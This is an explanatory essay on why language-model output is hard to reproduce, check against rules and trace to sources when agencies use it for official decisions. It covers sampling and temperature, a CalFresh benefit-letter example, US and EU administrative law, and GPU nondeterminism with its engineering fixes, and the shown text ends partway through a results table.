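# Why the output of language models is hard to verify and to trace to sources in government use

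## How a language model writes, and four things an agency may need to show

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Government agencies use such models to answer questions from the public, summarise case files and draft official letters. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) cites a test on tens of thousands of public-service questions in which the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, got inconsistent and sometimes inaccurate answers from leading models. The models also draw their words from a probability distribution, and critics hold that, even if errors became rare, an agency could not verify text produced this way, or trace it to its sources, to the standard that an official decision demands.

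### From scores to words

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a model that assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the preceding text. More precisely, it assigns probabilities to tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the textbook's example, a model given "so long and thanks for" might assign "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Because each token becomes part of the input for all the tokens after it, one different pick near the top of a letter can change everything below.

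The probabilities start out as scores. For each token in its vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them, the model computes a number called a logit, which may be negative. A formula called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a positive number that the system's operator sets. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to one.

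In a simplified example, a model writing a benefit letter has only two possible next tokens, "eligible" and "ineligible", with logits of 2 and 1. At T = 1, the exponentials are about 7.39 and 2.72, so "eligible" gets 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%, and "ineligible" gets 27%. With the same logits, lowering T to 0.5 changes the split to 88% and 12%, as doubling both logits would, and raising T to 2 flattens it to 62% and 38%.

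The computer then picks a token, either by sampling or by greedy decoding. Under sampling, it generates a random number between 0 and 1 and, at T = 1, writes "eligible" if the number is below 0.73 and "ineligible" otherwise. Greedy decoding uses no random number and always takes the most probable token, which here is "eligible". Operators usually call this "temperature zero", although the formula cannot take T = 0 because that would mean dividing by zero. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, that software offering this setting normally switches to greedy decoding instead.

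The difference between a very low temperature and greedy decoding is small in practice but matters for what anyone can prove. At T = 0.1, the chance of "ineligible" in the example is still about 1 in 22,000. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that at any temperature above zero, every token has a positive probability. Some systems exclude the least probable tokens, for instance by keeping only the 50 most probable (top-k sampling), but they do this without checking whether a token would make the letter unlawful.

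Most users of language models avoid greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, because it tends to produce generic, repetitive prose. The textbook's chapter *Large Language Models* says this is why sampling is the most common method.

### A benefit rule and one household

The details of the letter can come from a real case in Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*. They built a program that checks the reasons in benefit letters against the law and tested it on decisions about CalFresh, California's version of the federal food assistance programme. In 2020 San Diego County moved to end the benefits of a man who lived alone. He worked 14 hours a week at $12 an hour, which the county converted to $728.11 a month, and received unemployment benefit of $900 every two weeks, or $1,950.30 a month, so his gross monthly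 income was $2,678.41. The man accepted the amounts but had understood that the unemployment benefit would not count. It did count, and the state hearing upheld the county's decision.

In short, a household of one whose gross income exceeds $2,082 a month is not eligible. This household's income is $596.41 over the limit. An income below the limit is not enough to make anyone eligible, since residence, citizenship, savings and student status matter too.

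The $2,082 limit was 200% of the federal poverty level for one person. It applied from October 2019 to September 2020 to households with a status called modified categorical eligibility. The ordinary limit in those months was $1,354, which the man also exceeded. Limits change from year to year, and San Diego County's *Income Limits* page lists $2,610 for one person for October 2025 to September 2026.

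### Four things to show about one letter

Suppose the county has a language model write the letter refusing this household, and the man appeals. The county may then need to show that it can reproduce the letter, that the letter complies with the rule, where the letter's statements came from, and why the system produced it. People often use a single word like "verifiable" or "transparent" for all four, but the county could be able to show any one of them without being able to show the others.

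Reproducibility has the clearest definition. In *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) call a system reproducible if the same input, configuration and release version always produce the same output. Greedy decoding meets this definition on a machine that computes identically from run to run. With logits of 2 and 1, every run produces a letter stating that a household with $2,678.41 a month is eligible, but this repetition does not provide a source for the letter's figures or a reason for its conclusion.

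Whether a letter obeys the rule depends on the letter, the facts and the rule, not on how the text was produced. Sampled at T = 1, the same model will write "ineligible" in about 27 letters out of 100. Those 27 letters reach the outcome the rule requires, but they do so by chance, and the county may be unable to repeat the result. A checker that compares $2,678.41 with $2,082 would pass all of them. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla automate such comparisons with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical statements can all be true together. They stress that the check works whatever system or person made the decision.

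An agency may also need to show provenance, the record of where each statement came from. In the San Diego case, much of it can be reconstructed by hand. The unemployment benefit came from a payment verification report dated 11 June 2020, the working hours from the man's own report, and the limit from a table in a state handbook. But a decision can be wrong even when every statement in the letter has a correct source. This would happen if a letter cited the right documents for the wages and the limit but left out the unemployment benefit, and granted assistance because $728.11 is less than $2,082. A decision can also be right when a source is wrong. If someone used a model to redraft the 2020 letter today and it inserted the newer limit of $2,610, the refusal would still be correct because the man's income exceeds that figure too, but the limit would come from the wrong year.

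Why the system produced the letter is the hardest of the four questions to pin down. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually determined the output. Suppose the prompt included an old refusal letter, and the model copied the word "ineligible" from it, then added a sentence about income above the limit. Even if that sentence is true and gives a good legal reason for the refusal, it does not explain why the model wrote "ineligible". Nor does knowing the real cause make a letter lawful. Suppose the prompt had included an old *approval* letter instead. Engineers could run the model a few hundred times with and without it, and establish that the old letter made the model more likely to write "eligible". They would then know why a wrong approval went out, even if no two runs matched word for word and none of the letters gave a source.

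### The critics' argument

Vandeventer and colleagues make the most general case against language models in consequential decisions. Their concern is the substrate, their term for the material a model learns from. A language model learns from descriptions of the world, and they want decisions to rest on models trained directly on the underlying records. Vandeventer and both colleagues have ties to Duo Dimensio, a company that develops such systems. Those ties are a reason to read the half of the paper that proposes an alternative with some caution, but they don't make the argument wrong.

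The paper's central formal result is about lost information. Suppose a question has m possible answers and η bits of uncertainty about the answer remain after reading a description. Then any model, whatever its size, that works from the description alone errs with probability at least (η − 1) / log₂(m − 1). For example, if a case note records only that "income was too high" and 1,024 amounts remain possible and equally likely, η is 10 bits, and any model asked for the amount will be wrong at least 90% of the time.

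This argument applies only weakly to the benefit letter. For a yes-or-no question m is 2, and the formula then divides by zero, though the inequality it derives from still rules out certainty whenever any uncertainty remains. More importantly, the household's case depends on two incomes and a limit, which fit easily into a prompt, and Vandeventer and colleagues accept that language models are useful for small, self-contained tasks like this. They reply that supplying the data prevents only the loss of information. The output is still a sample, and the model still produces it from the source through a mechanism that nobody can inspect. In a case like this, their argument therefore rests mainly on those two objections.

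Chalkidis, Hershcovich and colleagues (2026) raise similar objections about government casework in *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment*. They argue that correctness in law means strict adherence to statute and procedure, and that "a probabilistic approximation of the law is insufficient". They add that a language model gives no verifiable trace of its reasoning, so an auditor cannot tell whether a decision came from the right provision or from a blend of training data.

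Neither paper sets the argument out in quite this form, but together they support the following version, which is about as strong as it can be made:

1. An agency may rest an official decision on a system's output only if it can reproduce the output, show that it obeys the rule, trace its statements to their sources and give a faithful account of why the system produced it.
2. The output of a language model is a sample from a distribution over sequences of tokens. Sampling is "the mechanism, not a setting", and temperature zero removes the variation only if hardware, batching and numerical software also behave identically from run to run.
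3. A model that assigns probabilities to tokens can make a lawful letter likely, but nothing in the model rules out an unlawful one.
4. What the model has learned sits in numerical weights and not in records. Attribution methods, which link an output to sources afterwards, only estimate the link. Retrieval, which fetches documents and places them in the prompt, identifies the documents but not the steps from them to the statement.
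5. An explanation that the model gives of its own output is more generated text, and it need not reflect what determined the output.
6. Larger models and further training do not change premises 2 to 5, because these follow from what a language model is. Guardrails, checkers, logs and human reviewers may supply the missing properties, but then those additions have the properties and the model does not.

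A language model is therefore not fit to make or justify official decisions. At most, an agency may use one to translate people's questions for a system that itself has the four properties, and to put that system's results into words.

This argument doesn't depend on how often models make mistakes, so it is hard to answer with a better benchmark score. A model that got 999 letters in 1,000 right would face the same objection.

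Premise 1 is a claim about law and institutions. Vandeventer and colleagues support it mainly from the supervision of banks, insurers and medical devices and from the EU's AI Act. The requirements of administrative law for a letter refusing food assistance are a separate question. The law may require less than word-for-word repetition, or something else.

The claim about sampling can be tested by direct measurement. Hydari and Iqbal call it "imprecise" to describe a model as inherently stochastic, because the same model can run with or without sampling, and a recorded seed (the starting value of the random-number generator) lets an operator replay the draws under matched conditions. Three publications examine how far this holds on real servers: Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*,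 and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

An agency can check whether the rule is obeyed by examining the model or the letters it writes. *BEAVER* (2025) describes a verifier for the model, which computes bounds on the probabilities of its outputs. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla's solver checks one finished letter at a time. Premise 3 is about the model, so a letter that passes the check does not contradict it, but the county may only need the letter to pass.

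A search engine returns links that a person can open, whereas a language model returns one composed answer, and *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* notes that its origins can be harder to see. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, reports that administrative staff consistently name unfounded output as a main barrier to adoption, and it recommends marking the source passage that supports each claim. A supporting passage need not be the one that led the model to make the claim, so evidence of provenance should include both experiments that trace outputs to training data and counts of how often cited passages support the claims. Premise 5 also calls for experiments, because a model's written reasoning can misrepresent the factors that drove its answer, as shown in work by Turpin and others on which Vandeventer and colleagues rely.

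The conclusion depends most on premise 6, because without it an agency could accept premises 2 to 5 and add the missing parts. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) takes roughly that position, arguing that language models are usable in rule-bound administration only insofar as officials can check the outputs against constitutions, statutes and procedure. Vandeventer and colleagues answer that if a system needs such an "exoskeleton" to be safe, "the substrate was wrong for the use". They extend the point to models that write and run their own code, because the result can be no more reproducible than the step that generated the code. Whether this still applies once an agency has inspected and saved the code is in dispute. The drawbacks of the alternative, explicit rule systems, are also in dispute. Chalkidis and colleagues, who favour such systems, concede that translating statutes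 into formal code has taken immense manual effort, and that the resulting systems often break on ambiguous input or on cases nobody modelled.

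## What public law requires of an official decision

Under American and European law, an agency has to give reasons for a decision, keep a record and let the affected person contest the result. These conditions, many of them older than language models, are looser than those in the first premise of the critics' argument, which holds that an agency must be able to repeat a system's output, show that it obeys the rule, trace its statements to their sources and explain faithfully why the system produced it. The law does not require an agency to produce the same words twice or prove mathematically that a decision is correct.

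### Reasons and records in American courts

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 tells courts to set aside federal agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The usual reading of those words comes from the Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*. The federal road safety agency had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because it had come to doubt that automatic belts would do much good. The Court sent the matter back, above all because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. It held that an agency must examine the relevant data and connect the facts it found to the choice it made. The agency's explanation fails if it overlooks an important aspect of the problem or contradicts the evidence, but a court may not overturn a decision merely because it would have chosen differently. Courts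 still apply this test. In *Hennepin County v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Columbia blocked new grant conditions partly because the agency had not explained them.

Judges test the explanation against the administrative record, meaning the material that the agency had before it when it decided. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), a dispute about a motorway through a park in Memphis, the Supreme Court refused to rely on statements that officials had prepared for the lawsuit and called for the full record from the time of the decision. This is a limited duty of provenance. For the San Diego benefit letter, the equivalent record would be the papers behind its figures, and presumably also the prompt and any documents that a retrieval system had placed in it. The rule does not require an agency to trace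 the model's phrasing to its training texts, just as it does not require an agency to explain how a caseworker learned to write letters.

The Chenery rule also requires courts to judge an agency's action only by the reasons the agency gave at the time. It takes its name from two Supreme Court decisions about one dispute. The Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let the managers of a utility company convert shares they had bought during its reorganisation, and had justified the refusal by principles that courts had developed for company managers. In 1943 the Court found that those principles did not support the order, and it declined to uphold the order on grounds that the Commission had not relied on. The Commission then reached the same result by drawing on its own experience with reorganisations, and the Court upheld the new order in 1947.

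Under this rule, a correct outcome may not be enough when a language model writes the letter. The redrafted refusal, for example, cites $2,610, which is the limit for a later year. A court applying Chenery would not normally supply the correct ground itself, but it could let the refusal stand if the mistake plainly made no difference, as in this case, where the income exceeds both limits. The mistake would matter more if the income were $2,300, which is over the correct limit but under the one in the letter.

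Lawyers and computer scientists both distrust "post hoc" explanations, but they use the term differently. In law, it describes a reason that an agency produces after it has acted, typically in court, while in research on language models it describes an explanation produced after the output it explains. Suppose a model drafting a county's decision letter writes "ineligible" and gives a reason two sentences later. That reason is post hoc in the technical sense, but once the county sends the letter, it is a contemporaneous reason in law. If engineers established two years later exactly what had made the model write "ineligible", their explanation might be perfectly faithful, but it still could not replace a bad reason in the letter.

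Courts occasionally ask whether a stated reason was the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court held that agencies must offer genuine justifications, and it rejected the government's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that the reason was contrived. This requirement is the closest American administrative law comes to requiring faithfulness. The case is an exception, because judges ordinarily presume that officials acted for the reasons they gave, and the challengers had unusual evidence to the contrary.

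The Administrative Procedure Act binds federal agencies, so it does not govern San Diego County directly. California has a comparable rule for decisions in individual cases. Under *Topanga Association for a Scenic Community v. County of Los Angeles* (1974), an agency must make findings that bridge the gap between the raw evidence and its decision. In the benefit case, the agency could do this in a few lines that give the two income figures, their sum, the limit and how the sum compares with the limit.

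### Notice to a person losing benefits

The constitutional guarantee of due process also applies to counties. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required New York City to hold a hearing before stopping a recipient's welfare payments, rather than afterwards. The recipient must get timely notice detailing the reasons, and must be able to appear in person, present evidence and confront adverse witnesses. An impartial official must then decide solely on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing, and must state the reasons and the evidence relied on. The statement need not be a full opinion or even formal findings.

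Under federal food assistance regulations, an agency must normally send a household a notice before reducing or ending its benefits. The notice must explain in easily understandable language what the agency proposes to do, why, and how to request a hearing. In California this letter is called a notice of action, and Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla point out that it is often the only visible account of how the county applied the rules. They conclude that reviewers should judge such explanations by whether they trace back to the law and allow a person to contest the decision. In their view, it is not enough for an explanation to accurately reflect a model's internal workings.

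Due process also treats mistakes as a risk for courts to weigh. *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a full hearing. The Court compared the person's interest, the risk of a wrong decision, the likely value of extra safeguards and the burden on the government. The test doesn't require the risk of error to be zero. A model's measured error rate would fit into the comparison, as would the value of a checker that catches errors before letters go out.

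Officials may act on uncertain facts. In most administrative hearings, the party with the burden of proof has to show only that its version is more likely than not. Once the hearing has settled the facts, though, the official must apply the correct rule. An official who has found an income of $2,678.41 may not treat the $2,082 limit as probably applicable, and a court can reverse a legal error however rare such errors are. The law therefore requires correct decisions, but it does not require proof in advance that every decision will be correct, because it relies on reasons and appeals to expose the wrong ones.

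### Federal rules for agencies' own AI

US federal agencies must also follow instructions from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees them for the president. Its memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact when the output is a "principal basis" for decisions with legal, material, binding or significant effect, according to IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*. This definition would clearly cover a model that decides who gets a federal benefit, but it might not cover one that only writes up a decision an official has already made.

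*Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, lists seven practices:

- testing before deployment
- an impact assessment
- continuing monitoring of performance and harm
- training for the staff involved
- human oversight and accountability
- remedies or appeals
- consultation and feedback

Mondaq's *Watch What the Federal Government Does, Not What It Says* adds that an appeal must include human review. If an agency cannot reduce the risks properly, OMB requires it to stop using the system. An agency's chief AI officer can waive individual practices but must publish the waiver.

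Testing and monitoring produce statistics about a system, the kind of evidence that the critics consider irrelevant. The memorandum gave agencies 365 days to document their compliance. That period ended in early April 2026, or on 15 April according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*.

OMB later added to these rules with *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04, 2025), which concerns the purchase of language models. It implements an executive order under which models that agencies buy should be truthful and ideologically neutral, and should acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. No title from M-26-02 to M-26-10 (March 2026) in the White House list of memoranda indicates that M-25-21 has been replaced.

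### Explaining an automated decision in the European Union

European law comes closer to the critics' fourth condition. The leading case, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her a poor risk. When she asked how it had reached that rating, the company replied that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. An Austrian court noted that this explanation was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

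The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice held that this means an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so a company cannot just send a complex formula or describe every step of the computation. It also cannot refuse to explain because the system is too complicated. For the kind of profiling in the case, the Court suggested it could be enough to tell the person to what extent a change in the data would have led to a different result.

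An expert in the Austrian proceedings had recommended that the company disclose much more: its formula, the value it gave the woman on each factor, the intervals behind those values, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check the calculation. The Court did not adopt this recommendation as the standard, but it held that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the protected information to the supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

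The words "actually applied" matter most for language models, because a fluent reason that had no part in producing the decision would not meet the duty. Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the gap between its real assessment and the one it had described. A printout of the model's weights, or of every calculation behind each token, would also fail, because the law requires a faithful account that a layperson can use.

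When an agency applies a fixed rule, it can explain a decision by stating what change in the data would have changed the result. The county could tell the man that he would have passed the income test if his income had been $596.41 a month lower. With sampling, the model's answer can change even when the data have not, so the agency cannot simply say that a lower income would have led to a different result. It would have to report how the change in income shifts the probabilities, or else fix the settings so that the same data always lead to the same result. The judgment does not settle whether probabilities would be enough. Repeatability may therefore matter to European law indirectly, as a means of giving an explanation, even though no provision requires it for its own sake.

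This GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. It may not apply if an official seriously reviews the case. The earlier *SCHUFA* judgment (2023) narrowed this exclusion by treating an automated credit score as itself a decision when the recipient draws strongly on it.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds duties for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists most of the high-risk uses relevant to public offices, including access to essential services (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). This category includes public benefits, though the Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks.

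Article 12 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires that high-risk systems be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs are meant to help identify risks, support monitoring after the system goes on sale, and let the organisation using it monitor its operation. The article specifies minimum contents, such as the times of use and the people who verified a match, only for certain biometric systems. An agency could keep such logs and still be unable to regenerate any letter the system wrote. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors don't satisfy even Article 12 when people and AI make decisions together, because many failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check what.

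*Article 13* of the Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the level of accuracy the user can expect and what may affect it, which implies that the system will sometimes be wrong.

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, if the decision is based on the system's output and significantly and adversely affects them. Unlike the GDPR right, this one does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it can cover a letter that an official has reviewed. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues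 that the right may have limited practical effect for that reason and because it covers only high-risk systems.

Most of these duties do not bind anyone yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending regulation of July 2026, kept the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 but postponed Articles 12 and 13 to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. Systems in service before that later date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which providers and public authorities must bring into compliance by 2 August 2030.

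Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the amendments did not postpone, so by its wording it has applied since August 2026. But it refers to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A claimant could argue that the list in Annex III is enough to identify the system, and an agency could reply that no system is legally high-risk yet. Until a court decides, the GDPR is the stronger basis for a claim about a fully automated decision.

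### Inconsistent officials and repeated errors

A second run of the model could word the letter differently without casting doubt on whether the county had met these duties. A different outcome is more serious, because American courts expect an agency to treat like cases alike or explain the difference. If chance led the county to approve some households and refuse others that were identical, it could not explain the difference.

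Human officials are inconsistent too, and defenders of language models can cite large differences between them. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) compared decisions by American asylum officers and immigration judges on applicants of the same nationality. In the Miami immigration court, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of asylum before one judge and an 88% chance before another. Some of the gap might reflect differences between the applicants' cases. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, addressed this in 2016 by statistically controlling for applicants' characteristics. It estimated that a representative applicant's chance of success varied between judges by 47 percentage points if they had applied on their own initiative, and by 57 points if they had applied as a defence against deportation.

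These figures undermine any argument that official decisions must be repeatable to be lawful, since much of the asylum system would fail that test. They are less relevant to the benefit letter. An asylum judge has to decide whether an applicant is telling the truth and what would happen to that person abroad, whereas the county has to add two numbers and compare the total with a third. Variation that is legally tolerated in asylum decisions would be hard to defend in that calculation. Even so, simpler work is not always accurate. The Department of Agriculture put the payment error rate in food assistance at about 11% for the 2024 fiscal year, counting both overpayments and underpayments, whether caused by households or staff.

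Critics can point out that an official is answerable in a way that a model is not, but American law limits the questioning of officials about their decisions. A claimant can confront a caseworker at a hearing like the one in *Goldberg*, and a supervisor can discipline or retrain a caseworker. Courts, however, normally review the reasons and the record without examining the official's thinking, with exceptions for strong signs of bad faith. In 1936 the Supreme Court held in *Morgan v. United States*, a case about stockyard charges in Kansas City, that the person who decides must actually consider the evidence. In 1941, in the same dispute, it held that the challengers should not have been allowed to question the Secretary of Agriculture about how he had reached his decision.

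The 1936 decision may help the critics more than the possibility of questioning does. If a clerk sends out whatever the model writes without considering the evidence, it is hard to say that any official has made the decision. Requiring a named person to review the file and adopt the reasons would meet that objection, provided the person actually does the review. It would also ensure that someone can be held responsible, regardless of how the first draft was produced.

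The critics also reply that a model can repeat one error at scale, and better hearings do not remove that problem. If 100 caseworkers each decide 1,000 cases a year, and the treatment of unemployment benefit changes the result in 5% of cases, one caseworker who wrongly leaves it out will get about 50 cases wrong. A single model that decides all 100,000 cases and makes the same mistake will get about 5,000 wrong. Greedy decoding would not help, because it makes the error more consistent. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used no language model, applied one unlawful method of averaging income to hundreds of thousands of people.

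A single correction can stop a shared error everywhere, but someone has to find the error first, and appeals are a poor way to do that. Each appeal concerns one household, and people appeal refusals, not approvals. If the model leaves out unemployment benefit, its mistakes will mostly be approvals, and few of the 5,000 households will have any reason to complain. An agency is more likely to notice the error by testing the model on many cases with known answers.

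## Why the same prompt can give different answers, and how output is made repeatable

A language model's output varies from run to run partly because operators usually set the program to sample each token at random. Fixing the seed of the random-number generator removes that variation. But rounding in the arithmetic that produces the logits also makes output vary, even under greedy decoding. Since 2025 engineers have learned to remove this numerical variation too, though doing so slows the model somewhat.

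### What a seed fixes

A computer's random numbers come from a formula, so the same seed always gives the same sequence. But a shared server handles requests in batches, and if it assigns random numbers by position in the batch, a request gets different numbers when its position changes. LMSYS, the group behind the serving software SGLang, solved this by letting each request carry its own seed. The software turns the seed into a random amount for each candidate token, adds these amounts to the logits and picks the token with the highest total. The amounts follow the Gumbel distribution, which gives each token exactly the chance softmax assigns it.

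Repeating the same random draw guarantees the same word only if the logits are also the same each time. If the logits for "eligible" and "ineligible" are 2 and 1, the probability of "eligible" is 0.73106, and a draw of 0.73105 produces that word. If rounding lowers the probability to 0.73104, the same draw produces "ineligible".

### From a rounding error to a different letter

Computers store most of the numbers in a language model in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, added the same eight numbers, whose exact sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different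 totals.

A large model performs billions of additions for each token, so their order matters. Models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have many cores working in parallel. Thinking Machines Lab explained that software for generating text almost never adds the cores' results in the order they arrive. The lab also multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same result to the last bit. It showed that differences in which core finishes first are not the main cause of changes in the order, although engineers commonly blamed them. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that some routines that unpack weights stored as compressed integers do add numbers in order of arrival.

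The order usually changes because of a change in the batch size, which is the number of requests the server is handling together. For each operation, the GPU runs a small program, called a kernel, that divides the work among the cores in the way that is fastest for that batch size. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request that needs the sum of four numbers. If the request is alone, the kernel splits the sum between two groups of cores, which compute (a + b) + (c + d). In a batch of four requests, each group has enough work to compute whole sums, so the calculation becomes ((a + b) + c) + d. For the numbers 1,000, 0, 4 and 4, the three-digit machine would get 1,010 when the request is alone and 1,000 in the batch.

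The server would repeat its output exactly if it received the same set of requests again. But a user cannot see or control the other requests, so the output seems to vary at random. In Cankaya's experiments, only the size of the batch affected the output, not the content of the other requests. The contents of another claimant's file therefore do not influence the letter by this route.

These rounding differences are ordinarily too small to reverse the order of two tokens with logits of 2 and 1. But if the logits are 1.5001 and 1.5000, a small error can decide which token greedy decoding picks, and the rest of the text can change with it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 chat requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two versions of a text typically agreed for hundreds of tokens. After the first difference, most pairs had almost no tokens in common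 at the same positions.

In the best-known demonstration, from September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common one 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens and first differed at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When Thinking Machines Lab switched to kernels that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 texts matched.

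Both birthplaces are correct, so a difference like this would not matter much in an official letter, but a change of outcome would. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested for such changes in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), using 500 questions based on real disputes. When they repeatedly asked leading models of the time the same questions at temperature zero, each model sometimes named one party as the winner and sometimes the other. Near-ties are likely on hard questions like these, which have arguments on both sides. They should be less common when a model compares $2,678.41 with $2,082, though an agency would have to test that on its own system.

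### Keeping the order of addition fixed

The simplest remedy is to process one request at a time, but this wastes most of a GPU's capacity. Thinking Machines Lab instead wrote batch-invariant kernels, which use the same order of addition for every batch size. They are slower because no single order is fastest for every batch size. On one GPU, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels and 42 seconds after one improvement.

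LMSYS built these kernels into SGLang and reported an average slowdown of about 34% in its two faster configurations. In one of its tests, 50 trials in the normal mode gave 18 different outputs, while all 50 trials in the deterministic mode gave the same one. The slowdown may shrink further. Cankaya notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for the batch-invariant kernels it wrote for its V4 models.

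Batch-invariant kernels slow every request in a batch, including those that don't need to be repeatable. Gond and colleagues tested SGLang with 11 simultaneous requests, of which only one had to be repeatable. Switching on the deterministic mode cut the server's total output from 931 tokens a second to about 415. Their own system, LLM-42, produced 911 because it checks only the requests that must be repeatable. It generates their tokens in the ordinary way, then recomputes a stretch of them in a group of fixed size, so that the order of addition is always the same. If the two versions match, the system releases the tokens. If they differ, it keeps the recomputed token at the first difference, discards the rest and continues from there. In the least favourable workload, it regenerated about 11% of the tokens.

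CoRun, which Zhao and colleagues developed at Tencent and two Chinese universities, keeps the batch size constant instead. Most ordinary kernels process every position in a batch the same way as long as the batch size stays the same. CoRun therefore processes each prompt separately, then always generates text in batches of 256, filling empty places with dummy requests. It generated 15% to 324% more text per second than the batch-invariant mode of vLLM, another widely used serving program. The padding wastes computation when a server has few requests. With a single real request, CoRun was slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode at batch sizes above 64.

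An agency that generates thousands of notices overnight could fill CoRun's batches. LLM-42 looks better suited to a general-purpose service where only a few outputs go into official decisions. CoRun's guarantee applies only while the hardware, software versions, number format and division of the model among GPUs stay the same. The direct test of its repeatability was small, covering 32 prompts on each of three models and comparing at most eight tokens per prompt. Zhao and colleagues also give a written proof, which assumes the kernels behave as described.

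### A machine-checked proof of repeatability

In *Vosti*, published in September 2026, Qin, Du and colleagues at Duke University present a system of the same name and go further by having a computer check most of the proof. They first define what a whole system must do to count as deterministic, because vLLM and SGLang offered deterministic modes without a formal definition.

The definition fixes a configuration: the model's weights, the number formats and everything about the hardware and software that affects the computed values. It then takes a request from each of two runs and compares their records, which list the logits and the chosen token at each position of the output. The system is deterministic if, for any two such requests,

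same prompt and same initial sampler state ⇒ record₁ ⪯ record₂ or record₂ ⪯ record₁

where ⪯ means "is identical, bit for bit, to the beginning of". The records may differ in length because one run may have got further than the other. The definition doesn't mention batches, so it covers anything else a server might do differently between runs. It is also stricter than a comparison of texts, because logits can differ slightly without changing the chosen token.

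Servers may also vary in whether they read a long prompt in one go or in pieces, whether they process the same tokens while reading a prompt or while writing an answer, and whether they reuse stored results from an earlier request that began with the same words. Qin and colleagues tested all three variations on the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, each with two versions of the software for attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones. With Meta's Llama3.1-8B, three of the four combinations passed every comparison. With Google's Gemma3-4B, all four failed some comparisons of every kind. The table gives the number of comparisons in which the logits matched exactly.

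| System and attention software | Different batches | Prompt read in pieces | Reading versus writing | Stored results reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FlashAttention 3 | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| vLLM, Triton | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
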